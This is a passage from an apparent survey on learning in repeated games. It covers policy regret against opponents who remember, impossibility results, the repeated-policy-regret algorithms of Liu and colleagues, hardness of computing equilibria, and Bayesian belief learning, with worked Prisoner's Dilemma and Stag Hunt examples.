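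The stability assumption is easy to satisfy. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (Saha, Jain and Tewari, 2012) showed that a player can make any low-regret algorithm stable by running it in batches of B rounds, as in the block method for policy regret. The paper defines stability by how much play changes from round to round, but the method also works for the definition used here. Changing the opponent's last m actions can affect only the first m rounds of each batch, so S(T) is at most 2mT/B. However, batching slows learning. With batches of √T rounds, regret rises from order √T to order T^(3/4), which for 10,000 rounds means 1,000 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

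Other guarantees against reactive opponents need restrictions too. Liu and colleagues require the influence of earlier rounds to fade exponentially, and one of their algorithms has a guarantee only if it fades very fast. In a two-player game, this means the probability that Bob plays an action after one history can be at most 8/7 of its probability after any other. If he cooperates half the time after one history, he can cooperate at most 56% of the time after another, which rules out even a rough version of tit-for-tat. A second algorithm allows sharper reactions but requires opponents to change their strategies slowly.

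Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) use a milder condition in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*. They study games with changing states, played over many episodes, and obtain policy regret of order √T when the opponent has a bounded memory, follows a fixed rule, and responds similarly to similar strategies. An opponent who cooperates as often as Ann's last strategy did would qualify, although he reacts strongly to large changes in her play. Their result covers one learner facing such an opponent, so it does not determine where two learners end up.

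## What no learner can guarantee against an opponent that remembers

A farmer who plants the wrong crop loses one harvest, but the choice does not affect next year's weather. Algorithms with low external regret cope with this kind of environment, however unpredictably it changes, because a bad choice lowers the player's payoff only in the round when the player makes it. Against an opponent who remembers, a bad choice can also lower payoffs in later rounds. A single move may end cooperation for good, and a learner may have to make that move to find out what it does.

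Suppose Ann and Bob have been cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 0. Bob may be using permanent punishment, or he may cooperate unconditionally. Both types behave identically until Ann defects. She should always cooperate with the first and always defect against the second, but she can only tell them apart by defecting. Against tit-for-tat, a single test defection costs her 0.2 in total, because Bob forgives her once she cooperates again. Against permanent punishment, it costs her 0.4 in every later round. If she keeps defecting after her first defection, her policy regret over 100 rounds is:

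| Ann first defects in | Regret against permanent punishment | Regret against unconditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 39.2 | 0 |
| Round 50 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Never | 0 | 40 |

Ann's two regrets add up to at least 39.2 no matter when she runs the test, even if she picks the round at random, so at least one of them is 19.6 or more. Over T rounds, that bound becomes 0.2T − 0.4. Ann cannot avoid this even if she knows that Bob is one of these two types.

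### An opening move that decides everything

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved in 2012 that every learning algorithm has this problem against some opponent with unlimited memory. In the first round, Ann's algorithm plays its most likely action with probability p. If she opens with that action, the opponent gives her 0 in every later round, whatever she does. If she opens with anything else, she gets 1 in every later round.

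Ann would have earned 1 a round by always playing another action, so her expected policy regret is about pT. With two actions, p is at least one half. Her external regret is zero, because in each round all her actions give the same payoff. The opponent needs to know Ann's algorithm but not the outcomes of its random choices.

An opponent can also defeat a particular algorithm without any irreversible punishment. If Ann uses Exp3, the bandit version of multiplicative weights, the opponent can run the same calculation on her past actions and payoffs. He then sets the loss from each action equal to the probability that Exp3 is about to play it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari report that Exp3 tends towards choosing all actions equally often, so with two actions Ann loses about one half per round. If she had always played the same action, the opponent's copy of Exp3 would have given it less and less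 probability, and her loss per round would have shrunk to zero.

### Three conditions on the comparator and the opponent

These results compare the learner with fixed actions. Liu and colleagues use a measure they call repeated policy regret, which has a stronger comparator. This comparator can follow a history-dependent strategy and change it from round to round, and the opponent reacts to everything it does. Liu and colleagues show that a learner can keep this regret low in general only under three conditions.

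**The comparator must change slowly.** Suppose Bob hides a coin with one side up and Ann earns 1 for guessing the side. In each round, Bob chooses the side that Ann's algorithm is less likely to guess, so on average she is right at most half the time. A comparator that can change its guess freely is right every time, so Ann's expected regret over T rounds is at least T/2. Bob does not need to react to her guesses, because anyone who knew her algorithm could have written out his choices before the game. Liu and colleagues therefore require the comparator's total change in strategy to grow more slowly than T.

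**The comparator must not have perfect recall.** A strategy that can depend on the whole history can also depend on the round number. A single fixed strategy can therefore encode any list of guesses, such as "heads in round 1, tails in round 2, tails in round 3". One such strategy matches all of Bob's choices, and Ann's regret is again at least T/2. Limiting how much the comparator changes doesn't help unless its memory is also limited.

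**The opponent must not have perfect recall.** For this condition, Liu and colleagues give Bob two extra moves, M1 and M2, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ann's payoffs, which are the losses in the paper with the sign reversed, are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob plays M1 or M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann defects** | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Bob opens with M1 or M2. In the second round, he copies Ann's first move if he opened with M1 and does the opposite if he opened with M2. He then repeats his second move for the rest of the game, so Ann's first move determines whether he cooperates or defects from then on.

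Bob knows Ann's algorithm. If it opens with cooperation at least half the time, he plays M2, and otherwise he plays M1. Either way, he defects forever with probability at least one half. Ann's best response from then on is to defect, which earns her 1 if Bob defects and 4 if he cooperates, so she averages at most 2.5 a round. Always cooperating would have earned 3 a round against M1, and always defecting 4 against M2. The gap is at least 0.5 a round, or 0.125 when the payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

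Bob could do more damage by switching between M1 and M2 at q = 1/3 instead of 1/2, where q is the probability that Ann opens with cooperation. Her regret per round is at least 2 − 3q after M1 and 3q after M2. If Bob chooses M1 when q is below 1/3 and M2 otherwise, her regret is at least 1 per round, or 0.25 after rescaling.

Bob needs to remember only the last round, but the T^(2/3) guarantee for opponents with bounded memory does not cover him, because he uses his own moves to store what Ann did at the start. Liu and colleagues exclude him by requiring the influence of earlier rounds to fade. If two histories have the same last L rounds, the probability of any action after one may be at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1. Bob breaks this rule for every γ if he is certain to cooperate after one history and certain to defect after another.

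The three conditions are necessary for a guarantee that covers all opponents, but some pairs of players can have low regret without meeting them. Tit-for-tat violates the fading-memory condition, yet when two tit-for-tat players face each other, each has almost no repeated policy regret.

### Even a slight reaction is enough

The opponents so far react strongly, but *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) showed that achieving no regret is impossible if even one player is slightly responsive. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) explain in their working paper that the guarantee fails for an amended regret, which includes the effect of a player's actions on the opponents' later behaviour. The guarantees for external regret still hold against every opponent.

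A small reaction can cause lasting regret if it never fades. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability 0.55 in every later round if Ann opens with the move he prefers, and with probability 0.45 otherwise. After the opening, her best reply is to defect, which earns 0.64 a round in the first case and 0.56 in the second. She doesn't know which opening he prefers, so whatever her strategy, for at least one of his two possible preferences she opens with the wrong move at least half the time and loses an average of at least 0.04 a round for the rest of the game.

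Because the 2018 definition of policy regret leaves Ann's opening move unchanged, it does not capture this loss, just as it does not capture slow reactions in the Stag Hunt.

### A partner who always forgives

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learner can guarantee success even against opponents who never punish permanently. In its model, Ann knows the payoffs and sees all of Bob's moves. The game goes on forever, and her regret is long-run average policy regret.

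Bob's strategy is called open-ended if each fixed action has the same long-run value after every history. Whatever Ann has done, she can still get the full value of an action by playing it from now on, though she may have to wait a very long time.

For example, suppose Bob uses fictitious play, which means choosing the best reply to the average of Ann's past moves. In the Stag Hunt, he hunts the stag only if Ann has done so in more than two thirds of the rounds. If she has hunted hares for 1,000 rounds, she must hunt the stag for more than 2,000 rounds before he joins her. She earns 0.1 a round until then and 1.0 a round afterwards. If she tested the stag for only 500 rounds, she would therefore badly underestimate its long-run value.

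Earlier algorithms for reactive opponents avoid this problem by assuming that the necessary test length is fixed or grows slowly. Loftin and Oliehoek call a strategy flexible if the average payoff of each action approaches its long-run value at a set rate, whatever the history. They show that fictitious play can be open-ended without being flexible.

Their main theorem concerns a game in which Ann and Bob each choose one of N meeting places and Ann earns 1 if they choose the same one. For any N of at least 3 and any learning algorithm, some open-ended strategy for Bob gives Ann a regret of at least

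½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

per round, where δ is a positive number that can be as small as Bob likes. The bound is close to 0.06 for three places, 0.32 for ten and 0.5 for very many. It is zero for two, so the theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The proof depends on whether Ann eventually settles on one place. Suppose first that she always does, and that there are ten places. Bob picks the place where she is least likely to settle, which has a probability of at most 0.1. He chooses places at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he goes to the place he picked whenever she went there in the previous round, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. Ann would have earned 1 a round by always going there. Instead, she most likely settles elsewhere and earns an average of 0.1 a round, so her regret is at least 0.8 − δ.

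Now suppose she never stops switching. Each time she moves to a new place, Bob works out from her algorithm how long she is likely to stay. He chooses at random until that time has passed, then joins her if she is still there and stays with her until she leaves. She nearly always leaves first, so she earns about 0.1 a round and never learns that staying anywhere would have earned her 1. Her regret is at least 0.9 − δ. Loftin and Oliehoek note that three earlier algorithms, including one by Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo, keep switching in this way and so fail against such a partner.

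If an algorithm settles only with some probability, Bob uses whichever of the two strategies does more damage, which gives the bound in the theorem.

The result has two limits. First, if Ann's algorithm might never settle, predicting how long she will stay can require a calculation that never ends, so no computer could carry out Bob's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed against all computable open-ended partners. Second, Bob's behaviour is strange if he also wants to meet Ann, since he misses her most of the time to mislead her. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners whose reactions make sense given their beliefs about the learner, which leads to the theories of belief-based learning in a later section.

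### When computing an equilibrium is itself hard

Players who know all the payoffs may still have trouble computing an equilibrium of the repeated game. For two players who care about their long-run average payoffs, Littman and Stone (2005) give a fast algorithm in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*. It is based on the folk theorem and finds strategies that need only a finite number of internal states.

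We can quickly compute the worst punishment for Ann by treating the stage game as a zero-sum game in which Bob's only aim is to lower her payoff. Computation time is therefore not what prevents Ann and Bob from learning an equilibrium of the repeated game, even though computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player stage game is hard in general.

Adding a third player changes this. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows that it is NP-hard even to approximate the worst punishment that two players can inflict on a third. A fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which none is known.

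Their proof uses the problem of colouring the n points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Two players each name a point and a colour. The third wins 1 by guessing which point one of them named, or if their answers reveal an invalid colouring. If a valid colouring exists, the first two can hold the third to 1/n by naming points at random and colouring them correctly. If none exists, the third can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). So anyone who could compute the worst punishment precisely enough could tell whether a valid colouring exists.

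The players might still be able to find an equilibrium without computing the worst punishment. Borgs and colleagues rule this out by adding a player called a kibitzer to an ordinary game. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the other players and an alternative action, and that player pays the kibitzer whatever the alternative would have gained. If the alternative would have lost money, the kibitzer pays the player that loss. No other payments take place.

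If Ann and Bob cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the kibitzer can name Ann and "defect" and collect 0.4 from her. The players can guarantee themselves at least 0 by playing best replies to each other, and the kibitzer can guarantee the same by copying one player's choice probabilities. All payments sum to zero, so everyone must get exactly 0 in equilibrium. If Ann and Bob ever played anything other than a stage-game equilibrium, the kibitzer could profit in that round and break even afterwards. They must therefore play a stage-game equilibrium in every round, just as they would if the game were played only once.

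A fast method for three-player repeated games would thus also find Nash equilibria of two-player stage games. That problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. The hardness result also covers approximate equilibria and any discount factor, but it concerns games with many actions, so small games can still be easy to solve.

The result means that no computationally efficient learning rule can be a best reply to itself in every game with three or more players, unless fast randomised methods can solve every problem in PPAD. If such a rule existed, running it for all the players would compute an equilibrium efficiently. In some games, a player whose opponents all use multiplicative weights would therefore do better with a different strategy. The argument does not apply to two-player games, where an equilibrium can be computed efficiently.

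Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, apply related techniques to Markov games, which move between states and are played over many episodes. Their regret compares a player with the best history-dependent strategy for an episode, so it counts opponents' reactions within an episode but not across episodes. For three players, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can give everyone vanishing regret in every such game, even if it knows the game and controls all the players. This again assumes that not all PPAD problems can be solved by fast randomised algorithms. A similar result holds for two players if they can respond only to the current state. In a stage game, by contrast, multiplicative weights gives every player vanishing external regret with little computation. The hard cases are general Markov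 games, so the theorem does not settle how hard learning is in a repeated game whose states record only the players' past moves.

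## Algorithms that minimise regret against reactive strategies

Policy regret compares Ann only with constant actions. Against a Bob who punishes only two defections in a row, she could gain 0.2 a round by alternating between cooperation and defection instead of always cooperating, but policy regret does not count this loss. Counting it requires a comparator that can follow a strategy that depends on the history. Researchers have designed algorithms for several such comparators. Their guarantees all require limits on how Bob may react, because no learner can guarantee low regret against every opponent with a memory.

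### Choosing from a list of strategies

Suppose Ann has a list of complete strategies, which computer scientists call experts, and has to learn which one to follow. *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment?* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) points out that because an ordinary experts algorithm keeps external regret low, it learns to follow the expert that always defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even against tit-for-tat. The paper's algorithm aims for a high long-term average payoff instead, and it can induce cooperation in that game.

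For example, suppose the list contains constant cooperation, constant defection and alternation, and Ann follows each expert for 20 rounds at a time. If Bob punishes only after two defections in a row, alternation averages at least 0.73 a round, constant cooperation at most 0.6 and constant defection at most 0.28. Ann learns to alternate if she rates the experts by these averages.

Their follow-up, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), presents a general method that does as well in the long run as the best expert on a given list. This guarantee is weak if every expert on the list does poorly, and long lists are slow to test. To test all 65,536 memory-2 strategies that do not randomise, Ann would have to follow each one long enough to see how Bob reacts.

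According to Liu and colleagues, the learner in Zinkevich's *Response Regret* (2005) chooses a mixture of strategies that depend on the whole history. The payoff of a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs of its parts, so finding the best mixture is a convex problem, and a learner that keeps improving by small steps cannot get stuck at a poor solution. But the storage needed grows exponentially with the length of the history. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a single strategy has to specify a move for each of 349,525 histories.

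### Repeated policy regret

Liu and colleagues also use history-dependent comparators, but they limit how much the distant past can matter. Let α_t be the strategy Ann uses in round t and β_t the strategy Bob uses. Write U(α, β) for Ann's expected total payoff over T rounds when both players start from an empty history. Then

repeated policy regret = max over σ in C of U(σ, β) − U(α, β),

where σ = (σ_1, …, σ_T) is the comparator's sequence of strategies and C is the set of sequences it may use. Liu and colleagues write the same formula with losses in place of payoffs.

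The comparator faces the strategies Bob actually used, but Bob's moves depend on the history the comparator creates. A change to σ_t therefore affects Ann's payoff in round t and in all later rounds. Because β_t can depend on both players' actions, the formula also covers a Bob who keeps defecting in response to his own earlier defection. Against the Bob who punishes only two defections in a row, constant cooperation now has regret of about 0.2 per round, because the comparator can use the rule "do the opposite of your last action".

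Two tit-for-tat players each have a regret of exactly 0.4, however long they play, because the best deviation is to defect only in the last round. If a comparator defects in any earlier round, changing that one move to cooperation loses Ann at most 0.4 in that round. In the next round, Bob copies a cooperation instead of a defection, which gives her 0.6 more if she cooperates and 0.8 more if she defects. The change gains her at least 0.2 overall, so the best comparator cooperates in every round but the last.

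The formula can miss part of Bob's reaction if he is learning too. It takes the sequence β_1, …, β_T as given, although Bob might have learned different strategies if Ann had played differently. If we instead treat his whole learning rule as one history-dependent strategy, the formula includes what he learns. But multiplicative weights gives old rounds as much influence as recent ones, which violates Liu and colleagues' fading-memory condition.

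### Three ways to handle a non-convex problem

Repeated policy regret is hard to minimise because Ann's payoff is not a simple function of her strategy. Suppose Bob copies her last action in the Stag Hunt, and she hunts the stag with the same probability x in every round. From the second round on, she averages

0.5 − 0.1x + 0.6x².

Ann's payoff is 0.5 at x = 0 and 1.0 at x = 1, but it falls as x rises from 0 to 1/12. If she starts below 1/12 and improves by small steps, she ends up always hunting hares. The payoff has a squared term because x affects both her own action and Bob's reaction to her previous one. When strategies depend on the history, the payoff contains products of probabilities from many rounds.

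Liu and colleagues propose three methods. In all of them, Ann learns Bob's whole strategy after each round, although in an ordinary repeated game she would see only his moves.

The oracle method gives Ann a subroutine that finds a nearly best strategy for any payoff function, convex or not. She divides the game into episodes. In each round, she uses the subroutine to find the strategy that would have done best so far in the episode, with random noise added to the calculation. Starting afresh in every episode lets her keep up with a changing comparator. If P is the comparator's total change in strategy, the episodes last (T/P)^0.4 rounds and the regret is of order T^0.8 P^0.2, plus errors from the subroutine and from ignoring the distant past. Such a subroutine may be computationally intractable, so the result mainly shows that low regret is possible in principle. The constants are also so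 large that, for two players with two actions each, a one-round memory and P = 1, the bound falls below 1 per round only after about 10^27 rounds.

The one-step method replaces the regret with a simpler one that Liu and colleagues call local:

local regret = max over σ in C of Σ_s [U(α with σ_s in round s, β) − U(α, β)].

Each term in the local regret is Ann's gain from changing her strategy in only one round, an idea taken from the test for subgame perfection. Two tit-for-tat players each have a local regret of 0.6, because a single defection is profitable only in the last round, where it gains 0.4, and two rounds earlier, where it gains 0.2.

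Each term is linear in σ_s, so Ann can keep her regret low by making small adjustments. After every round, she moves her strategy slightly in the direction that raises her payoff, then replaces the result with the nearest strategy whose memory fades fast enough. If she looks back m rounds, her local regret per round is of order 4^(m+1) √(P/T) + ((2N + 1)γ)^(m+1), where N is the number of players and γ measures how slowly memory fades. With two players and γ = 1/8, the second term drops below 0.01 at m = 9. Reducing the first term to 0.01 then takes about 10^16 rounds, even if P = 1 and we ignore the hidden constants.

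In the Markov-game method, each state is a record of the last M rounds. Ann chooses an occupancy measure rather than choosing a strategy directly. This measure gives the long-run share of rounds in which the players are in each state and take each pair of actions. Her average payoff is linear in these shares, and dividing the shares for a state by their total gives the strategy used in that state.

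The shares also describe Bob's behaviour, which Ann does not control and does not yet know when she chooses. So after each round the algorithm compares the behaviour her shares imply for Bob with his actual behaviour, and adjusts the shares to keep the total mismatch small. This works only if Bob changes his strategy slowly. If Δ is the total change in his strategy plus the total change in the comparator, reaching a regret of ε per round takes on the order of Δ/ε⁴ rounds, with constants that grow quickly with M.

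| Method | Restrictions on Bob | Regret per round, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Memory fades exponentially | (P/T)^(1/5), plus approximation errors |
| One-step | Memory fades exponentially | 4^(m+1) (P/T)^(1/2) + ((2N + 1)γ)^(m+1), for local regret |
| Markov-game | Remembers M rounds, sometimes explores, changes slowly | (Δ/T)^(1/4) |

### How much reciprocity the assumptions allow

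The guarantee for the one-step method requires γ to be at most 1/(2(N + 2)), which is 1/8 for two players. This requirement leads to the 8/7 limit on how far an action's probability can differ between histories, which rules out tit-for-tat. The proof for the oracle method uses the same approximation, so it needs the same limit.

The limit applies to both of Bob's actions, so his probability of cooperating can differ by at most 1/15 between histories, from 7/15 to 8/15. If Bob reacts only to Ann's last move, constant cooperation earns Ann as much as constant defection only when this difference is at least 1/3.

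A longer memory does not help Bob. Cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by at least 0.2 in the current round. In the next round it raises Bob's probability of cooperating by at most 1/15, and his cooperation raises her payoff by at most 0.8, so she gains at most 0.053. His reactions to older moves are limited more tightly, to 1/127 one round later and 1/1023 the round after that. Even counting the further reactions that Bob's own changed moves can set off, her total future gain is below 0.07. Defection is therefore Ann's best choice after every history, whatever strategy Bob uses within the limit.

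A learner with vanishing repeated policy regret against such a Bob must defect in almost every round, as a learner with vanishing external regret does. The same holds for local regret, where Ann's own later moves also react to her defection. This raises her possible loss to at most 0.18, which is still less than the 0.2 she gains. So under the conditions that guarantee the one-step method works, two players who use it in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up close to mutual defection.

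The Markov-game method allows far more reciprocity. It only requires each player to choose at random with some small probability after any history. Suppose Bob does this 10% of the time and otherwise copies Ann's last action. He cooperates 95% of the time after she cooperates and 5% after she defects. If Ann also randomises 10% of the time, her average payoff is 0.56 if she otherwise cooperates and 0.27 if she otherwise defects. She therefore has to cooperate to have low regret against Bob.

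### From low regret to equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove three theorems that connect these measures to equilibria of the infinitely repeated game under long-run average payoffs. All three assume that every player and every comparator explores at random, as in the Markov-game method, so the equilibria hold only against deviations that also explore.

Theorem 5.4 applies when all players have low repeated policy regret over T₀ rounds. If they then stop learning and repeat the T₀ strategies they used, in the same order, for ever, their play is an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium. If each player's regret was of order T₀^p P^(1−p) for some p below 1, a deviation gains at most about (P/T₀)^(1−p) per round. The theorem covers only deviations to strategies that change slowly. Random exploration makes the equilibrium subgame-perfect because it gradually erases the effect of any starting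 history. The equilibrium is the whole repeated sequence, including the strategies played while learning, so the players' final strategies need not be an equilibrium on their own.

Two players may not both be able to reach such low regret with the Markov-game method. Ann's regret bound includes the total change in Bob's strategy divided by her step size. If Bob runs the same algorithm with the same step size, his total change can be as large as the step size times T. The ratio is then of order T, and the bound guarantees nothing. The method works for both players only if their strategies settle down faster than in this worst case.

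Theorem 5.5 uses local regret and removes the restriction to slow deviations. If every player's local regret is of order T₀^p, even against comparators that change arbitrarily, repeating the sequence gives an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium with an error of order T₀^(p−1). The comparators must be allowed to change arbitrarily because the proof uses the history at which Ann's strategy is furthest from optimal, which can differ in every round. The one-step method does not meet this condition because it guarantees low regret only against comparators that change slowly. Liu and colleagues leave finding an algorithm that meets it to future work.

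Theorem 5.7 comes with an algorithm that all players run on the Markov game for T₀ iterations. They then use a shared random draw to pick one iteration and follow its strategies. This produces an approximate subgame-perfect coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to another strategy before knowing the draw, however fast that strategy changes. The stated error is of order T₀^(−2/7), but the proof supports only T₀^(−1/5). It divides the game into stretches of K rounds. The learning error per round grows like K^1.5/√T₀ and the error from joining the stretches shrinks like 1/K, so the two balance at K = T₀^(1/5).

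None of the three theorems favours cooperation, because mutual defection satisfies them all. If both players defect whenever they are not exploring, neither reacts to the other, so neither can gain by cooperating more.

### An experiment with the Stag Hunt

Liu and colleagues tested the one-step method in the Stag Hunt, which has two pure one-shot equilibria. Both players used the method with a learning rate of 0.01 and a memory of one, two or three rounds. They ran the experiment 10,000 times from random starting strategies, with 100,000 iterations per run. They report that the players reached the better equilibrium, worth 1.0 to each player, more often.

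Players who ignore the history and adjust their probabilities in small steps towards higher expected payoffs provide a baseline. They end up hunting the stag only if their initial probabilities of doing so add up to more than 4/3. With random starting points, this happens in two cases out of nine, and the average payoff over all starting points is about 0.61.

A little reciprocity can matter here. If Bob doesn't react to Ann's choices, she gains by hunting the stag only if he hunts it more than 67% of the time. If hunting it also raises the probability that he hunts it in the next round by 1/15, and she plans to hunt it again, the threshold falls to about 57%. Players who start near the threshold can therefore move towards hunting the stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a little reciprocity cannot matter, because defecting earns at least 0.2 more whatever Bob does. The experiment concerns which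 of two one-shot equilibria the players reach, and it provides no evidence that the method produces cooperation where the single round has only a bad equilibrium. Liu and colleagues mention provable results on equilibrium selection as a possible next step.

### Opponents who react to whole strategies

Research on Markov games with many episodes uses a different kind of reaction, in which Bob responds to Ann's strategies instead of her individual moves. Arora writes Bob's strategy in episode t as R(π^(t−m+1), …, π^t), where the π's are Ann's strategies in the last m episodes, including the current one, and the rule R never changes. Once Ann has kept the same strategy π for m episodes, Bob's reply settles at a fixed strategy R∞(π). If V(π, g) is Ann's expected payoff in an episode when she plays π and Bob plays g, then

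policy regret = max over π of Σ_t [V(π, R∞(π)) − V(π^t, g^t)],

where g^t is the strategy Bob actually used in episode t. The comparator stays fixed from one episode to the next, but π can depend on what Ann has seen within the episode.

If each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is an episode, and Bob cooperates with the same probability x as Ann's current strategy, Ann's average payoff is 0.2 + 0.6x − 0.2x². This rises to 0.6 at x = 1, so she has to cooperate to keep her policy regret low.

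Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider the opposite kind of opponent, who answers each of Ann's strategies with the reply that gives her the lowest payoff. In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, Ann's best strategy against this opponent, together with his reply, is a Nash equilibrium. The standard problem of learning such an equilibrium is therefore a special case of minimising policy regret, and an existing algorithm solves this case with regret of order √T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this opponent always defects, so a learner with low policy regret against him defects too.

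## Learning by forming and testing beliefs about the opponent's strategy

Regret-minimising algorithms compare strategies by what they would have earned. Ann could instead try to work out which strategy Bob is using and choose her best reply to it. She begins with a prior, a probability distribution over Bob's possible history-dependent strategies, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. Because a strategy specifies a move for every history, her belief also covers how Bob would react if she changed her play. Economists call this belief learning. The survey *Belief Learning* applies the term to any player who optimises, exactly or nearly, against a forecast of the opponent's moves.

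### When each player's belief includes the truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that play eventually comes close to that of a repeated-game equilibrium if each player's prior gives some weight, however small, to the strategy the other player actually uses, and each plays a best reply to their own belief. The players need to know only their own payoffs.

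The first step of the proof is to show that Ann learns to predict Bob's moves. Suppose her prior gives his true strategy a weight of 0.01 and he does not randomise. Then the probability she assigned in advance to his whole sequence of moves is at least 0.01, however long they play. That probability is the product of the probabilities she gives his actual move in each round, so it at least halves whenever she gives his move a probability of one half or less. This can happen in at most six rounds. By the same reasoning, she gives his move a probability of 0.9 or less in at most 43 rounds. If Bob randomises, her forecasts approach his true probabilities.

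Each player then chooses a best reply to an almost correct forecast of what will happen. But Ann may still be wrong about how Bob would react to moves she never makes. Kalai and Lehrer therefore change the strategies after histories that do not occur, replacing each player's real reaction to a deviation with the one the other player expects. This does not change the path of play. Neither player has a reason to deviate from the altered pair, because each was already replying optimally to those expected reactions.

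The theorem therefore covers the path of play, not what would happen after a deviation. Suppose δ = 0.9 and both players in fact cooperate unconditionally. Each believes with probability 0.9 that the other would punish a defection permanently, and with probability 0.1 that the other cooperates unconditionally. Cooperating is worth 0.6 a round. Defecting for good would earn 1.0 at once and then an expected 0.28 a round, for a discounted average of 0.352. Both therefore cooperate forever, and neither discovers that the other would not punish a defection.

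Their actual strategies are not a repeated-game equilibrium. Each could earn 1.0 a round by defecting, so each has a policy regret of 0.4 a round. Two players who really used permanent punishment would also cooperate in every round, but they would be in equilibrium.

The players' priors determine which equilibrium path they reach. Suppose that δ is still 0.9 and each player thinks the other either always defects or uses permanent punishment. If both give constant defection a probability of 0.90, opening with cooperation is worth 0.222 and opening with defection 0.208, so they cooperate for ever. If they give it 0.95, cooperation is worth 0.201 and defection 0.204, so they defect for ever. In both cases, each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses.

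### Why it is hard to believe in the truth beforehand

No belief lets Ann learn to predict every strategy Bob might use. Whatever forecasting rule she uses, Bob could have a strategy that cooperates whenever she thinks he will probably defect and defects whenever she thinks he will probably cooperate. She would then assign his actual move a probability of at most one half in every round. She has to restrict her belief to a smaller set of strategies, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies only if Bob's strategy is among those she can learn to predict.

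Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough and both optimise, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

Nachbar's 1996 draft of the paper illustrates this with Matching Pennies, in which Ann wins 1 from Bob if both choose the same side of a coin and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose each thinks the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin in every round. Ann's best reply is to see what Bob plays first and match it from then on, while Bob's is to see what Ann plays first and play the opposite from then on, and neither of these strategies is among the three that the players consider possible.

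If both open with heads, Ann stays with heads and Bob switches to tails for good. Ann has now seen heads followed by tails, so she concludes that Bob is tossing a coin. Every move is equally good against a coin toss, so she can keep playing heads, and this is optimal given her belief, although she loses every round from then on. In the only equilibrium of this game, both players toss a coin in every round.

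Adding strategies to Ann's list does not help. For any deterministic rule she might adopt, Bob has a strategy that follows the same rule but always chooses the side that beats her. Nachbar calls this strategy the rule's "evil twin". If the twin is on Ann's list and she can learn to predict it, she will come to expect a loss in every round. She could break even by tossing a coin, so her rule cannot have been a best reply. The same problem arises if she randomises, because a randomised strategy is a best reply only if every deterministic rule it mixes is one too.

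Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, states the conflict as three conditions on the sets of strategies the players consider possible:

- each player can learn to predict any strategy in the other's set;
- each player has a nearly best reply in their own set;
- the sets are diverse, so that they contain simple variations on their own strategies, such as the same rule with the actions relabelled.

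The three cannot all hold in Matching Pennies, Rock-Paper-Scissors and many coordination games, however patient the players are. The usual limits on complexity, such as allowing only strategies that remember one round or that a computer program can carry out, all produce diverse sets. In other games without a weakly dominant action, the theorem applies only to impatient players. In the Stag Hunt, the proof works for discount factors below about 0.18.

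The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is a dominant action. Suppose each player thinks the other either always cooperates or always defects. Always defecting is the best reply to any such belief, and it is one of the two strategies each player considers possible for the other, so all three conditions hold and both players defect forever.

Fictitious play violates the second condition in most games. It is equivalent to Bayesian learning by a player who is certain that the opponent draws every move independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. Two optimising players do not behave like that, so each is wrong about the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this learner always defects, because she believes that her moves cannot affect Bob's later moves.

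Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that the first condition is stronger than necessary. For play to approach equilibrium, players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set. This weaker requirement is compatible with the other conditions in many games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Nachbar suggests that his diversity condition may also be too strong, because it ignores payoffs, and a prudent player who considered them might reasonably rule out some strategies.

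The difficulty also depends on meeting the same opponent every time. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) studies Bayesian players who are randomly matched with a new opponent each period. For a broad class of priors, play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the stage game as the players become patient and long-lived. Patient players can experiment freely because no later opponent will punish them for it. But random matching also removes the reactions that sustain cooperation, so play in the Prisoner's Dilemma approaches mutual defection.

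### Testing a belief and drawing a new one

A Bayesian who gives a strategy zero prior probability can never come to believe in it. Dean Foster and Peyton Young avoided this problem in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). In their model, each player holds one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy and plays nearly a best reply to it. Players occasionally test their hypothesis against the opponent's recent moves, keep it if it fits, and otherwise pick a new one at random. Nachbar notes that such a model cannot be Bayesian, because the players discard the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give them.

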